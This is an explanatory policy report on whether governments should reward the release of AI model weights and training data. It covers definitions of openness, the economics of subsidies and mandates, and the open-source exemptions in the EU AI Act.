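# Government incentives for releasing AI model weights and disclosing training data: the case for and against

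## What does it mean to release a model openly?

A company or university that has trained an AI model can keep it on its own computers and sell access, as OpenAI does with GPT-5 and Anthropic with Claude. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which together determine how it responds. Anyone can then download the model, run it and change it. A few developers publish the training data and code as well. Some governments already reward such openness with lighter legal duties or public money. What they get in return depends on which of these things the developer has published, but in everyday use people call a model "open" without saying which.

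A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service its developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its training pipeline, meaning the code, settings and records needed to turn the data into the finished model.

### How training produces weights

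A large language model is a very long calculation that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Engineers set the layout of the calculation, called the architecture, before training starts. The weights are the numbers inside the calculation. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

Training corrects them in small steps. The training program feeds in a passage of T tokens and scores the predictions with a quantity known as the loss:

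L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. The program then works out, for each weight w, which way a small change would lower the loss, and moves the weight that way: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. In later stages they adjust the same weights with other material, such as example answers to questions, or judgements about which of two answers is better.

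Releasing a model openly means publishing a file of numbers, called weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes. It fits on a single hard disk, but running the model at a useful speed takes a rack of expensive processors.

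### What the holder of the weights can do

Someone with the model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without telling anyone. Prompts stay on that hardware, which matters to a hospital with patient records, and the model works without an internet connection. The developer cannot see, limit or filter what the user does.

A researcher with the weights can also trace how the model arrives at its answers, while a customer of a closed model sees only the answers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who tests a downloaded model knows it is the same model she will run. The operator of a closed service can swap in a different model without notice.

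Published weights also allow fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It uses the same kind of update as the original training but needs far fewer examples, so it costs a small fraction as much. People often leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small add-on. The makers of BgGPT, a Bulgarian model, built it by continuing to train Google's Gemma 2. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals to help with harmful requests. However, Zingg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's initial training limited what fine-tuning could add. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide what to allow.

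Distillation, which is easy to confuse with fine-tuning, means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from its own, much larger R1. Distillation doesn't strictly require the larger model's weights. Answers from a closed service are enough, so some developers forbid customers, in their terms, to train other models on the outputs.

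Finally, the holder can keep the model. Users can lose access to a closed model if its owner retires it, raises the price or obeys a government. Zingg and colleagues mention that the US government recently put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy this way, but it becomes outdated, and a user who cannot train models still depends on somebody else for the next one.

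Doing any of this requires adequate hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a 2026 survey of 1,411 developers in which infrastructure and computing costs were the most common difficulty, at 27%.

### The parts of a release

Weights, data, pipeline, documentation and licence are separate things, and a developer can open some and withhold others.

Openness is hardest to define for data. Zingg and colleagues count data as open if the developer publishes all or a large portion of the material from every stage of training, including any text that another model generated. They accept a list of web addresses in place of the data if it is precise enough for others to rebuild most of the collection. Such lists go out of date. For example, the books portion of RedPajama, a public dataset, has disappeared, and the licence on a collection of Finnish news texts has changed.

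An open pipeline includes at least the code for filtering the data, for each stage of training, and for evaluating and running the model. Beyond that there is no agreed list, and developers differ on whether to include settings, training logs, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training).

Technical documentation describes how a model was built, tested and meant to be used. It takes little work to publish compared with the other parts, and most open-weight releases include some. Xinhua reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a technical report and some of its training infrastructure, but did not mention the training data.

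A model's licence sets what people may do with the files they download. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow almost anything. Others ban certain uses or require users to negotiate new terms once some condition is met. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, records that on 4 September 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence, while the developer IFM released K2-Horizon under Apache 2.0. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no licence. It adds that software licences suit weights poorly because weights are data, not code. Whether anyone can hold copyright in weights is still unsettled.

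The table follows the classification that Zingg and colleagues drew up in October 2026, which leaves licences and documentation aside. (They work at ETH Zurich, one of the institutions behind Apertus, although their paper is fairly sceptical about what full openness achieves.)

| Level | Weights | Data | Pipeline | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | no | no | no | OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 |
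| Open-weight only | yes | no | no | Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Meta's Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Open-weight with pipeline | yes | no | yes | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open-weight with data | yes | yes | no | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Fully open | yes | all or most | yes | Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 |

The middle rows have few examples, and Zingg and colleagues found no notable developer that publishes its data or pipeline while withholding the weights. The bottom row slightly overstates how open its models are. NVIDIA withholds data it has no right to redistribute, and other language models, whose own training may be secret, generated some of the later training data for both Nemotron and Apertus.

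### Two definitions of openness

A government that wants to reward "open" AI needs a test that a model can pass or fail. Two organisations have each proposed a test, and the two work differently.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition sets a single threshold. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "Data Information". This is a description of the training data, rather than the data itself, that is detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

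The Linux Foundation, an industry body that hosts open-source projects, published its Model Openness Framework in March 2024. It is a ladder with three rungs, and each includes everything on the one below:

- Class III, "Open Model", takes the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short summaries of the model and of the data (a model card and a data card).
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, plus the evaluation data.
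- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints.

White and colleagues' framework separates completeness (how many parts of a model are available) from openness (whether the licences are free of restrictions), and a model needs both to qualify for any of its levels. BLOOM, a model from a large research collaboration, does not qualify because its licence restricts some uses. The older GPT-J qualifies as open because EleutherAI released it under Apache 2.0.

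In a checklist that accompanies its definition, the Open Source Initiative describes its requirements as a threshold across the framework's classes, but they don't match any single class. OSI requires the code used to prepare the data, which the framework requires only in Class I. Yet OSI treats the model card and evaluation results as optional, while the framework requires them even in Class III, the lowest class. A release could therefore satisfy OSI's definition without qualifying for Class III, and a typical open-weight release with good documentation could qualify for Class III without satisfying the definition.

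The second case is much the more common. When OSI's volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo and three others passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Things had not moved much by August 2026, when Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that OSI requires. (The ten criteria that Mozilla prints next to this result come from OSI's older definition for software, so the finding on data is the safer part to rely on.)

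### Does "open source" require the data?

Much of the press ignores both definitions. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that "open source", for AI models, mainly means open weights. OSI rejects that usage, but some critics think OSI's own definition requires too little of developers.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends its position in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which sorts training data into four kinds. Developers must share data that they can legally pass on. They must say where to find public data that others can inspect and data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee. For data that nobody can share, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough. OSI argues that requiring developers to release every document would confine open-source AI to a small niche, with almost nothing in medicine,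 because the law often lets developers train on material but not republish it, and what counts as public domain varies by country.

OSI also argues from its software definition, which requires source code because that is the form in which a programmer would choose to modify a program. People who modify a model rarely go back to the raw data and instead start from the weights and the training code.

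Critics, including Zingg and colleagues, consider OSI's data rule insufficient. Zaitsev argues in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* that a model doesn't count as open source unless anyone can get its training data for free. Other critics, summarised in Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion*, say that withholding data damages reproducibility, transparency and security. However, Mozilla and EleutherAI endorsed OSI's definition, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. EleutherAI publishes its own training data, so it has little to gain from a loose rule.

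Whether a description of the training data can stand in for the data itself depends on what source code was meant to provide. If it was meant to let people change a program, OSI is mostly right to accept a description, since fine-tuning works without the original data. A hospital can also use a good description to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. But a description is a poor substitute if the purpose was to let strangers check what went into the program, because nobody can search it for a particular copyrighted book or for the answers to a test on which the model later scored very well. Both purposes are legitimate, and a government could reasonably pay for either, but it should know which one it is paying for. A reward for "open source AI" would cover Qwen 3 as newspapers use the term, exclude it under OSI's definition, and reach only a handful of models if releasing the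 data were a condition.

The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, published while OSI was drafting its Open Source AI Definition, also raises a fairness problem. Closed developers have probably trained on the same legally doubtful collections as open ones, but proving it against them is harder and more expensive, so the legal risk falls on developers who disclose their data.

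### Release goes one way

A developer can release the weights of a closed model whenever it likes. Alibaba, for example, offered a preview of Qwen3.8 in July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow. Once the weights are out, however, the developer cannot reverse the release. It can delete its own download page, but other people keep their copies, and fine-tuned versions circulate under new names. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of open-weight models. Z.ai, which publishes such models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

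Correcting an open-weight model is nearly as hard as recalling it. A company that runs a closed model can fix it for every customer at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a new version, which users may not install. This works fairly well for ordinary software, because a security hole endangers the people running the program, so they want the patch. Zingg and colleagues observe that when a model gives dangerous help, the victims are third parties, and the person misusing it has good reason to keep the old copy. They conclude that a developer has to test a model before release on the assumption that somebody will tamper with it.

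A developer that waits can still choose between releasing the weights and withholding them, but publication is irreversible. This isn't a decisive argument for waiting, because delay has drawbacks and protects little if an equally capable model is already public. But a government that subsidizes release can only stop paying, not recall the model, so any safety condition must take effect before the weights are published.

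### Who publishes the leading open-weight models

Models from Chinese companies account for most downloads of open language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads for Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models took the lead only in the summer of 2025. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, nearly half of the total, and 69% of the new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026 started from a Qwen model.

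Download counts are a crude measure. Automated test systems fetch small models over and over, while a company that downloads a huge model once and serves it to thousands of people counts once. Among the largest models, those above 250 billion weights, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. Other measures still point the same way. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026)

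In a study of AI research papers, Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use among papers that relied on a single model family. According to the study, this should not be read as a move towards transparency, since researchers have mainly shifted to Chinese models that happen to be open-weight.

Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek hold most of the top places for popularity on Hugging Face, and developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to 凤凰网's account of the site's autumn report, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). In November 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily describes as the largest open model in the world. Z.ai, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Tencent also publish open-weight models.

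Meta's Llama models once led the field in the United States, but a more mixed group of developers now leads. NVIDIA publishes Nemotron, Google publishes Gemma, and OpenAI publishes the gpt-oss models alongside its closed ones. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, with 952 billion weights, and Arcee AI released Trinity-Large. Original American models of that size are rare. Most US releases above 100 billion weights in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which cites Hugging Face's summer review. Mistral remains the main European developer. *Latest open artifacts (#22)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a broadening field, with newer entrants such as Zyphra, Cohere and Poolside.

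Fully open models account for a small share of open-model downloads. Ai2's OLMo family had 14.8 million downloads by late March 2026, about one for every 64 of Qwen's.

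## Why might a government have to reward openness?

Developers publish plenty of model weights but very little training data, and most do so for commercial reasons. The economic argument for paying them is that a developer that gives a model away receives only a little of the value others get from it, so it may release less than would be best for everyone. Showing that developers release too little is harder, because they already release so much without being paid.

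### Value the developer can't collect

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Street lighting is the usual example. Published weights come close, because a thousand firms can run copies of the same file, and a developer that chose a permissive licence can't charge any of them. A cleaned and documented training dataset has the same properties. Before release, however, the developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, so the developer decides whether the model becomes a public good.

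*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls large models "impure public goods" because copying the weights is free but running them takes processors and electricity. It compares them to a library whose books are free but which is so large that visitors need to hire a guide. The paper concludes that release alone won't spread the benefits, and calls for public money to run, adapt and update models too. If this is right, a government that pays only for the release will mostly help people who already have the hardware to run the models.

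Markets can produce too little openness in two ways. A company may keep a finished model closed even though others would gain more from its release than the company would lose. It's also possible that nobody trains the model, because investors see no way to earn their money back. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that some open-weight labs struggle to raise capital for this reason. According to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic alone received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to US startups in the first half of 2026. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, since investors may have preferred the companies with the best models.

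For ordinary software, at least, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou have estimated the value of open code. Their Harvard Business School paper, whose abstract the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, values widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion on the supply side, roughly what it would cost to write it again. It puts the value to users at $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. That second figure is rough, and *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, from the Linux Foundation, gives the study's range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The value to users is so large mainly because many firms would each have to replace the same code if it did not exist.

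People who write open-source software collect a tiny part of its value. They wrote the existing software for whatever they did get in return, so their small share doesn't show that they write too little. The ratio of total value to what developers collect is also probably much smaller for AI models, which cost more to run and go out of date faster.

### Why companies publish weights anyway

Closed labs sell access to their models to recoup the cost of building them (Fortune, 2026). *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture firm Foundation Capital, argues that the model is the product for a few frontier labs, but a cost, a complement or a building block for everyone else. A company that sells something people use with models gains when models are cheap.

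NVIDIA, which sells the processors, is the clearest case. It plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company also spent $6 billion to license technology from the model developer Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers. A Chinese commentary, *英伟达开源战略升级* (鲍), summarizes the logic as free models and paid computing.

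Releasing open models could also help NVIDIA depend less on a few large customers. Three direct customers supplied 54% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2026, and some of the biggest buyers of AI hardware, such as Amazon and Google, now design their own chips. Selling to thousands of smaller firms that run open models would be safer. By training large models, NVIDIA also learns where its hardware is slow before it designs the next generation.

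Others sell services based on the models they release. Alibaba, for example, publishes Qwen and charges for running it on Alibaba's cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists several ways to earn money from open models: adapting them for particular customers, hosting them, and selling agents that carry out tasks inside a company. Openness also helps with hiring, since many researchers want to publish. Programmers who have learned to work with one family of models also tend to stay with it.

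These motives can change quickly. Meta, which makes its money from advertising and so had few model sales to lose, gave away its Llama models through 2025. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. By August it was promising to publish them, according to Fortune (2026), and in October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta has no obligation to publish the weights of its next model.

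They also encourage the release of weights much more than the release of data. NVIDIA is a partial exception. Invezz (2025) reports that it released Nemotron 3 with a training corpus of nearly 10 trillion tokens and detailed recipes. This makes sense for a chip seller, because anyone who uses the corpus to train a model will need even more processors. A cloud company gains far less from publishing its data and risks lawsuits. Non-profits such as Ai2 publish data because open research is their purpose. They have little revenue to lose, so they need a government to fund the training of models rather than compensate them for giving models away.

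### What a reward has to cover

A developer that decides on financial grounds will release a model in return for a reward if:

reward > lost revenue + added legal exposure + documentation cost − private gains from openness

Lost revenue is what customers would have paid for access to the closed model. Legal exposure is an expected cost, so a one-in-ten chance of a $200m judgment counts as $20m. The figures below are invented.

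| | Weights only | Weights and data |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $60m | $60m |
| Added legal exposure | $0 | $20m |
| Documentation cost | $2m | $5m |
| Private gains from openness | −$30m | −$30m |
| The reward must exceed | $32m | $55m |

If the government offers $40m for weights alone, the developer releases the weights, ends up $8m better off, and discloses no data. Disclosing the data would cost this developer another $23m, so while the $40m offer stands, the government has to offer more than $63m to get both. If it had rewarded only the two together, anything above $55m would have been enough.

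The government can also satisfy the inequality without paying cash. For example, a law that removed the $20m of legal exposure would lower the price of weights and data to $35m. In practice, the government doesn't know any of these numbers, while the developer has a fair idea of them and good reason to exaggerate its losses.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, derive a similar condition from a game between two companies. One builds a general model and the other fine-tunes it for a special use. The government sets a threshold θ, between 0 and 1, for how open a model must be, and a penalty p that the builder pays if it falls short. Being exempt from a costly legal duty works the same way. Rearranged slightly, their condition for the builder to open its model up to the threshold is:

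p ≥ θ · (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here α₁ is the performance of the fine-tuned model, which in this game equals the revenue it brings in. The builder gives up its share of that revenue, δα₁, and pays α₀ to document and release the model, a cost that rises with the model's initial performance. In return it gains εα₁ in reputation and saves cα₁ in hosting costs, because users run the model themselves.

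Since the openness threshold θ multiplies everything else in the formula, a stricter definition of openness needs a larger inducement. If the threshold is too strict for the penalty, the developer keeps the model fully closed and pays the penalty. If both are very high, the developer withdraws the model from the market. Better models are also more expensive to open, which matches developers' habit of releasing weaker models and selling the best ones. However, Qiu and colleagues treat openness as a single smooth scale and include no separate legal risk for publishing data, so their formula probably understates how hard that step is for many developers.

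### Paying for releases that would have happened anyway

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the incentive. Suppose that openness brings the developer in the example $70m instead of $30m. It would then gain $8m by publishing the weights without a reward, so a $40m payment would only add to its profit. If a government pays ten developers $40m each, and seven would have published anyway, it spends $400m on three extra releases, or about $133m per extra release.

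A developer's business gives some indication of what it would have done without a reward, though nobody can observe this. NVIDIA announced on 1 December 2026 that the first of its Nemotron 4 open models will come out in early 2027, so a new prize for open weights would mostly reward a decision it has already made. A company that has kept every comparable model closed is a better candidate, but an expensive one, because it probably has the most revenue to lose. Rewards for disclosing training data should change more decisions, because so few developers publish their data.

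Hedlin wants the US government to make an advance market commitment, a promise to pay a set sum to any American lab that delivers an open-weight model meeting fixed criteria for performance and safety. He thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars. The proposal is hard to judge because it could help a startup that cannot raise money today, but Meta and NVIDIA could also collect unless the criteria exclude them.

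### Open-washing

Some developers call their models open while withholding what matters, a practice known as open-washing. Whether a developer is doing this depends partly on whether "open source" requires releasing the training data. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), David Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at Ai2, classes Ai2, EleutherAI and Hugging Face as "mostly open" and Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral as "mostly closed", although those four have all published weights.

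The label brings a developer little more than goodwill unless a government rewards it. With a reward on offer, the developer in the example will take $40m for being "open source" if the rules let weights alone qualify. A vague test also encourages developers to choose which model to open. Qiu and colleagues mention that Google releases less capable open models alongside its stronger closed ones. That isn't dishonest, but developers lose the least revenue by opening such models, so they will open them first if the payment per open model is flat.

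### Harm that the developer doesn't pay for

When developers decide whether to release a model, they ignore most of the benefits and harms to other people. If someone uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the cost. A release is worthwhile for society when the benefits to others exceed the harm to others plus the developer's own net cost. In the example, publishing the weights costs the developer $32m. If other people gain $100m and suffer $80m of harm, the release leaves society $12m worse off, but a $40m reward would still persuade the developer to go ahead.

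The size of the harm is disputed. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter Fortune reported on, accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that defenders need capable models too. Atkinson argues that open developers often break the same copyright and privacy rules as closed ones, that there is little evidence they benefit society more, and that only genuine non-commercial research deserves a safe harbour.

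His argument implies that whether to compensate the developer for the $20m of legal exposure in the example depends on the source of that exposure. If it is the expected cost of groundless lawsuits, compensation is reasonable. But if the developer owes the money to authors whose books it copied without permission, disclosure has only revealed the debt, and a subsidy makes taxpayers pay it.

### What a subsidy for open-source software bought

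Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency awards contracts, starting at €50,000, to maintain open-source software that many other programs depend on. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) tries to estimate what the money added. It matches 12 funded repositories, belonging to the Python Package Index, RubyGems, Fortran and curl, with 62 unfunded ones that were similar in popularity and in how much other software relied on them. It then uses the unfunded group to project how each funded repository would have developed without the money.

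Funded repositories had about 144% more commits (recorded changes to the code) than projected, and about 176% more proposed changes that maintainers accepted. New bug reports and requests rose by 249%, but the number that maintainers closed didn't rise significantly. The number of contributors didn't change measurably. The estimate for new releases was negative, just short of statistical significance. It seems the people already working on these projects did more, and few newcomers joined.

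That is encouraging on additionality, but Domenech Burin works at the agency, the uncertainty ranges are wide, and she could not use the best comparison group, which was projects that the agency shortlisted but had no money to fund. A bigger limitation for AI policy is that all of this software was already open. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to what might happen if a government paid for the upkeep of a public dataset, but it offers almost no evidence of how much it would take to persuade a company to open a model that it could sell.

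### Doing nothing, or making disclosure compulsory

The case for doing nothing is fairly strong where weights are concerned. Companies already publish very capable models for their own reasons, so a reward risks paying for decisions they have made, and it may add to harm that nobody can undo. Nor do the companies themselves put a bounty on releases at the top of their list. The signatories of the industry letter ask for wider access to computing, investment in shared datasets and tools, and no premature restrictions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked Washington in August to remove hurdles for American open models. (Computing and datasets cost public money as well, but they go to people who build models, whether or not a particular company decides to publish.)

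Government inaction is harder to defend for training data than for model weights. Developers rarely gain enough from disclosing their data to cover the cost, and outsiders who want to check a model have no way to pay the developer to disclose it.

A government could also require disclosure rather than reward it. The treasury would pay only for enforcement, and officials wouldn't have to guess how much revenue developers would lose. A requirement would reach developers whom no affordable reward would persuade. It would also address the Open Source Initiative's complaint that the legal risk falls on developers who are honest about their data, since all developers would have to disclose theirs.

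Such a law has to cover closed models too. The developer with $70m of private gains, for example, comes out $8m ahead by publishing weights. If the law demands the data only from those who publish weights, publishing would leave the developer $15m worse off, so it keeps the model closed. If closed developers face the same duty, it bears the cost of disclosure either way, and publishing the weights is still the better choice.

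Very strong openness mandates can also backfire by raising early prices, as Xu and colleagues show in a formal model. In it, an established developer licenses an AI model to a company that builds a product on it, and a rival AI model arrives later. The company gets better at using the first model with practice, which makes switching less attractive. When this effect is strong, the developer charges a low fee at first to lock the company in, and stays only partly open. If a law requires full openness, the rival becomes so easy to adopt that the developer can no longer keep the company as a customer. The developer therefore raises its fee at once, and the company may invest less in its product than it would without the law. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the company's experience carries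 over to other models.

They find that subsidies can backfire too. A small subsidy for using a model sometimes benefits everyone, but under other conditions the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and becomes less open. But this subsidy pays for use, so we can't infer from it how a payment tied to openness would perform.

In the model, the developer can also keep charging a licence fee under full openness, which fits restrictive licences better than permissive ones. Full openness is an extreme case, and existing disclosure laws in Europe and California require much less.

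Requiring disclosure looks best when the information is cheap to provide and useful from every developer, such as a list of training data sources. Publishing an entire training corpus in usable form is expensive, and researchers may need only a few good ones, so it makes more sense to pay developers who volunteer. Requiring companies to release weights would be much more drastic, because a company that expects to give up its model has little reason to spend billions training it.

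## Where does the law treat open models more lightly?

A government can reward openness without spending money, by excusing open models from duties that apply to closed ones. The European Union's AI Act exempts them mostly from paperwork. A bill in the US Congress would exempt "fully open-source" models from new disclosure rules, and the White House has reportedly left open-weight models out of a voluntary security review.

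An exemption for open models is easiest to defend when publishing the model already achieves the duty's purpose. If a developer has posted a good public description of its model, a regulator gains little from receiving its own copy. But published weights don't show which books the developer trained on, and someone still has to test whether the model can help a criminal break into a bank. Exempting open models from duties to disclose training data or run such tests needs a different justification, usually that the country wants more open models.

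### The EU's exemption

The AI Act places duties on whoever puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, which usually means its developer. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes about that much, so nearly every well-known language model qualifies.

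Article 53(2) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act excuses developers of open-source models from two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) excuses them from appointing a representative in the EU. Neither exemption covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
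| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | only with systemic risk | no | yes |

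The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the Act, gives two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. But an open release may reveal very little about what the developer trained on or how it dealt with copyright, so the copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory.

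Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Act accepts as open-source

Under the guidelines, anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users.

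The guidelines aren't quite consistent on whether a licence can ban particular uses. One paragraph allows no restrictions beyond requirements to credit the developer and pass the model on under similar terms, but another accepts safety-related restrictions if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. BLOOM fails the Linux Foundation's framework because its licence restricts some uses, but it might pass the EU's test under the second paragraph.

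The developer also can't charge for access, directly or indirectly. It loses the exemption if it gives academics free use but bills companies, offers the model only on its own website alongside advertisements, or collects personal data in return for access (except strictly for security). It may sell optional support or a premium version with extra features, provided the free model works without them. Giving away weights and charging for cloud hosting, as Alibaba does, looks compatible with these rules.

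Finally, the developer must publish the weights, along with information on the architecture and how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product. The developer does not have to publish training code or data, so a typical open-weight release under a permissive licence can qualify, although it would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. These are the Commission's interpretations of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

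The Commission is also lenient towards people who adapt models, which matters most for open models because anyone can adapt them. Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, their documentation only has to cover the changes and the new data.

### Where the exemption stops

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model isn't among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

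The legislators write in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse such a model. That seems right, because although outsiders can test published weights for dangerous abilities, by then nobody can undo the release.

A model can have a very large number of weights and still fall below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each training token. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and keeps the exemption. A model with 400 billion weights trained on the same number of tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁵ and loses it. But many of the largest open-weight models use only a small part of their weights for each token, and only that part counts in the formula. A model with a trillion weights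 that uses 40 billion at a time would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the same number of tokens, well below the threshold.

Distillation creates another gap. When a developer distils a small model from a larger one, the Commission does not count the computing that went into the larger one, so a very capable open model can stay exempt unless the Commission designates it.

One of the counting rules favours open data. The computing used to generate training text with another model counts towards the threshold only if the developer keeps the text private. The Commission says this is because public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text, so the advantage is probably unintended. Still, a developer just over the threshold could in principle get back under it by publishing the generated text.

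### Does the exemption work against better documentation?

Exempting developers from documentation requirements is a slightly odd way to encourage transparency. The loss to the public depends on who would have read the documents.

The technical file for the authorities describes the training process, the data, the test results, and the computing and energy used. A developer must give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, only on request, and the public never sees it. An exempt developer discloses less but does so publicly, so the public loses no information through the exemption and may gain a little.

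Companies that build products on an open-source model are entitled to less information about its training data than those that build on a closed one. The developer of a closed model must tell these companies what types of data it used, where the data came from and how it chose the data. The developer of an open-source model has to publish only its usage information and the training summary. A firm that makes software for screening job applicants would want more detail, because biased data could get it into trouble.

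Article 25(4) of the Act may fill some of this gap. It requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, to agree in writing with the system's maker on what information to provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a written agreement will work when people download a model without contacting its developer. The requirement won't apply before December 2027.

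I think the conflict is real but modest. The EU dropped the documentation requirement for open developers, but it could have avoided most of the conflict by letting them publish the documents instead of filing them.

The exemption is probably a weak incentive. It saves a company the cost of the two sets of documents and the representative, and a company that expects to lose $60m in sales, like the invented developer in the earlier example, won't publish its weights for that. The exemption probably benefits mainly universities and small developers that would have published anyway, so it adds few releases, though sparing them the paperwork may be worthwhile.

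### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the exemption for open-source models. Its one change to the chapter on general-purpose models concerns how the Commission approves codes of practice. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page still exempts open-source models.

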